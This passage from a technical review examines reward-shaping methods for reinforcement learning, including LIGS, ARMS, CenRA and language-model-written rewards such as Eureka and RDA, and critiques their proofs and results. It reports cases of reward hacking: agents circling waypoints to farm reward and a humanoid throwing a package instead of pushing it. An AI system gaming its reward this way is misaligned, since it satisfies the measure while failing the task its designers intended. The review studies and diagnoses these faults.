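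The main change is that the Generator's exploration bonus rewards unfamiliar combinations of state and joint action. Suppose two agents have five actions each and must both choose "collect" beside an apple. Only one of their 25 joint actions works, and with five agents, only one in 3,125 would. If the bonus depended only on the state, it would fade as the agents kept returning to the apple, even if they had never tried to collect it together. Including the joint action keeps the bonus for collecting together high until they try it.

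Mguni and colleagues claim that the team's best possible return is the same with and without the Generator. This follows if the shaping rewards cancel, as in ROSA. In a corollary, they make the stronger claim that the Controllers' policies at any equilibrium of the game with the Generator solve the original team task.

The two robots seem to be a counterexample. If both go to the light crate and the Generator leaves shaping off, neither robot gains by switching crates alone. The Generator gains nothing by turning shaping on either, because the shaping rewards cancel and each activation is penalized. This is an equilibrium, but the team earns 0.5 instead of 1. The corollary holds if a "solution" only has to be an equilibrium of the original game. But then it can't support the further theorem that the team earns at least as much with the Generator as without it, because a team that would have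 settled on the heavy crate by itself might settle on the light one with a Generator.

The experiments compared LIGS with five other methods. The most informative comparison is with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, because LIGS used MAPPO to train the Controllers. In a grid where agents had to collect apples together and lost reward for trying alone, LIGS did best. In a second grid, designed to lead agents into a poor joint policy, MAPPO took about 400,000 episodes to match LIGS. In a third, where the only reward was 1 for getting an apple before an opposing team, MAPPO and LIGS both did well. The third grid was the most direct test of sparse rewards, and it gives little evidence that the Generator helped.

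A plot from the first grid is better evidence that the Generator learned where to add reward. The Generator turned shaping on near the apple only when both agents were within two squares of it. Visit counts alone wouldn't explain this pattern, unless the agents had already learned to arrive together.

LIGS also had the highest median win rate on all five maps in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each agent controls one unit. On one map, MAPPO needed over a million extra steps to catch up. Mguni and colleagues ran each method only three times per map. If LIGS and MAPPO were equally good, LIGS would have the higher median win rate on all five maps about once in 32 tries.

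### ARMS and the ranking of runs

SORS trains a reward network to rank an agent's runs in the same order as the environment reward. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) applies this idea to teams. It alternates between training the agents on the learned reward and training the reward network on pairs of stored run segments.

Their theorem also assumes that the other agents' policies are fixed. If the learned reward ranks all of one agent's possible runs in the original order, that agent's best responses don't change. If this is true for every agent, whatever the others do, the Nash equilibria don't change either.

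The proof requires a deterministic environment and treats the other agents as part of it, so they must act deterministically too. However, Abboud and Gal define policies as random and train them with versions of PPO. Suppose a robot can carry a box alone for a reward of 0.6, or wait for a partner who comes half the time, for a reward of 1 if the partner comes and 0 if not. Carrying the box alone is better, since waiting earns 0.5 on average. If the learned reward for carrying it alone is 0.2 and the other two rewards are unchanged, the three outcomes stay in the same order, but waiting becomes the better choice. An agent that sees only part of the map has a similar problem, because it also has to average over things it doesn't know.

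Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on teams that had to reach a series of goals on a 20-by-20 grid without blocking each other. A planner marked each agent's route with waypoints, and the agent received a reward of 0.01 for stepping onto one. To make the reward sparse, they gave out the accumulated amount only every 10, 20 or 30 steps. The table shows the total environment reward for 16 agents that each trained with PPO, averaged over ten seeds. The middle column's potential is based on distance.

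| Steps between payouts | No shaping | Hand-written potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

ARMS had no advantage when agents received each reward immediately. Its results with long delays are surprising, because the reward network trained on segments of only 16 steps. With a 20-step delay, any payout in a segment includes rewards from at least four steps outside it. With a 30-step delay, almost half of all segments contain no payout.

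But agents could earn a high reward without reaching their goals. With a 20-step delay, the 16 agents trained by ARMS together reached about one goal in every two episodes of 256 steps. Many learned to collect reward by moving back and forth over a waypoint. A perfect copy of the original ranking would have had the same fault, because this movement also earned reward from the environment.

Raising the exploration setting from 0.023 to 0.35 increased the number of goals reached per episode to about eight for 16 agents and 30 for 32 agents, though results varied widely. Abboud and Gal give these figures only for ARMS, so we can't tell from them whether ARMS reached more goals than the other methods. On 50 new maps, teams of 16 trained by ARMS had about two collisions per step, compared with about three for the other two methods.

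The learned reward also had faults. In one example, it added up to more along a longer path to the goal (0.22) than along a short one (0.20).

### One reward agent for several tasks

When each Controller works in its own environment, the Controllers can't affect each other, so there is no need to consider equilibria. Ma and colleagues extend ReLara to this case with CenRA, a centralised reward agent. It learns from the pooled experience of all the Controllers and rewards each of them as ReLara does, so the form of its reward doesn't guarantee that the best policy is preserved either.

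CenRA balances its tasks by drawing more experience from those that are unlike the rest and those where the Controller has recently earned little reward. In four mazes, its average score was 0.91, compared with 0.80 for ReLara, which gives each task a separate reward agent. Without the balancing, CenRA's average fell to 0.72. It also fell below ReLara's in the other two groups of tasks that Ma and colleagues tested this way, so sharing a reward agent without balancing led to lower scores than using separate ones.

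They also paired trained reward agents with untrained Controllers on new tasks, both with the reward agent still learning and with it frozen:

| New task | Still learning | Frozen | ReLara from scratch | No reward agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-task robot-arm benchmark | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Maze with a key and door | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Picking up objects in 3D | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

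The frozen agent's rewards can't adapt to the new Controller, so its lead over the last column suggests that it had learned something reusable about the tasks. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because ReLara's new reward agent, which starts out giving more or less random rewards, did worse than the frozen one. A frozen, untrained reward agent would be a cleaner comparison. The 3D task shows that continued learning can still add a lot.

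### Language models that write the reward

A learned reward agent has to discover from experience that a key opens a door. A language model can read this in the task description and write a reward for picking up the key before any Controller has reached the goal. Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and others introduced in 2023, made this approach popular. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes how Eureka works. The language model writes several reward functions as code, and a reinforcement learner trains a policy on each. Eureka keeps the best reward functions and gives the model statistics on each part of the reward, which the model uses to write the next set.

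These statistics don't show what the robot did. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to stand behind a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. When trained with Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package there.

Reward Design Agent (RDA) addresses this by giving the model videos. It first splits the instruction into subtasks. After each round of training, the model scores every subtask in the videos, describes what went wrong and revises the reward code. In the package task, the model detected that the humanoid was pushing with its torso and multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by a contact measure that is zero unless both hands touch the box. This removes the incentive to collect one reward while ignoring the other. The code also sets negative products to zero.

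Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks for robot arms and four tasks for humanoids, with three seeds each. To measure alignment with the instruction, they had GPT-4.1 rate five videos of each policy four times each on a five-point scale, then converted the average to a 0-to-1 scale. They measured success with the benchmark's yes-or-no test of whether the robot completed the task.

| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
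|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The paper's text gives higher scores for the hand-written humanoid rewards (0.25 for alignment and 0.08 for success), but these are still far below the other two methods' scores.

On humanoid tasks, RDA scored higher than Eureka on alignment, but Eureka completed more tasks. RDA selects its best reward using GPT-5's ratings of how well the videos match the subtasks, and GPT-4.1, a model from the same company, then grades the result in a similar way. Some of the gain in alignment may therefore come from behaviour that such models rate highly. Human ratings would test this. Even so, the difference between throwing a package and pushing it is easy to see, and adding video analysis to a version of Eureka raised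 alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 on two tasks.

### How these rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied rewards written by language models on 13 tasks, nine of them in small grid worlds and four with simulated robots. They identify two common faults and a rarer one:

- Reward flooding, where small payments for routine actions outweigh the reward for finishing.
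- Misunderstanding the environment, such as confusing the number for one action with the number for another.
- Bonuses too small to guide the agent.

In one case of flooding, the model gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward in a task with a key and a locked door. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Walking around a two-by-two block takes four steps forward and four turns, so each lap added 0.08 to the agent's reward, with no deduction to cancel it.

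Their method for repairing such faults trains an agent for 500 episodes and checks the results against fixed rules. For example, if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the program sends the language model a warning about possible reward hacking. The model can then revise its code, up to three times in all. The table gives success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten seeds, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model.

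| Task | No shaping | First attempt | With revisions | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8-by-8 grid | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

In the last two tasks, agents did better without shaping, so a reward written by a language model can hurt performance even after revision.

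It is less clear that the revisions work because each failure is diagnosed. When the model received only the success rate and average reward, its score on the corridor task fell from 87% to 12%. Adding a general list of common faults, but no diagnosis of the model's own code, brought the score to 71%. Wang and colleagues then gave the model the same list and a full description of the environment before its first attempt. Across three language models and two tasks, revision raised the success rate in five of the six comparisons and lowered it in the other, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the benefit may therefore come from warning the model in advance. Writing four rewards and picking the best after a trial, a simpler relative of ORSO, was also competitive.

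The automatic warnings can make a good reward worse. In two running and hopping tasks, the environment never reports success, so the success rate stayed at 0 and the high rewards triggered a warning every time. In response, the model removed useful parts of its reward. The hopping robot scored 525 with these revisions, compared with 882 for plain PPO with the same total number of episodes.

Wang and colleagues say that their rewards do not guarantee policy invariance, because the code need not take the potential form. They note that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone prevents loops but can still change which route is best.

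A designer could restore the guarantee by asking the language model for a potential instead of a reward. The model might write a function that returns 0.2 once the agent has the key and 0.5 once the door is open. Fixed code would then compute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and set the potential to 0 at the end of the run. The model could still choose a potential that slows learning, but it couldn't make walking in circles the best policy.

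### A learned Shaper and a language model compared

| | What it observes | When it revises the reward | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSA's Shaper | Each state and the rewards | After every 128-step rollout | Network weights and maps of the added reward |
| Model in the failure study | Task description, its earlier code, summary figures and warnings | Up to three times, after 500 episodes each | The code |
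| RDA | Instruction, code, reward logs and videos | Four times, after full rounds of training | The code, the subtasks and the reasons for each change |

In the humanoid tasks, RDA trained each policy for 10 million steps before revising the reward. ROSA's Shaper would have updated about 78,000 times in the same number of steps. The Shaper can therefore respond while the Controller is still learning, as long as its feedback is good enough to guide the changes. RDA's language model revises the reward far less often, but it can base each revision on a task description and on what went wrong in earlier runs.

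Slow revision also makes the reward easier to analyse. In the failure study, the final Controller trains on one fixed program throughout, so its value estimates never contain rewards from an earlier version. RDA can start a new round from the previous round's best policy, which saves time but may carry over behaviour learned under the old reward.

Code is easier to check than a neural network. Anyone who reads a line that rewards every step forward can work out that an agent could collect reward by circling. A program could also run the reward function on many loops and test whether the discounted rewards cancel. Wang and colleagues test only that the code runs without errors before training begins, which would not catch a reward for circling or discounted rewards that fail to cancel. Reading the code has limits, especially when a reward combines many terms with different weights. The torso-pushing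 humanoid's reward did include a term for hand contact, and RDA detected from the videos that the reward for forward motion had outweighed it.
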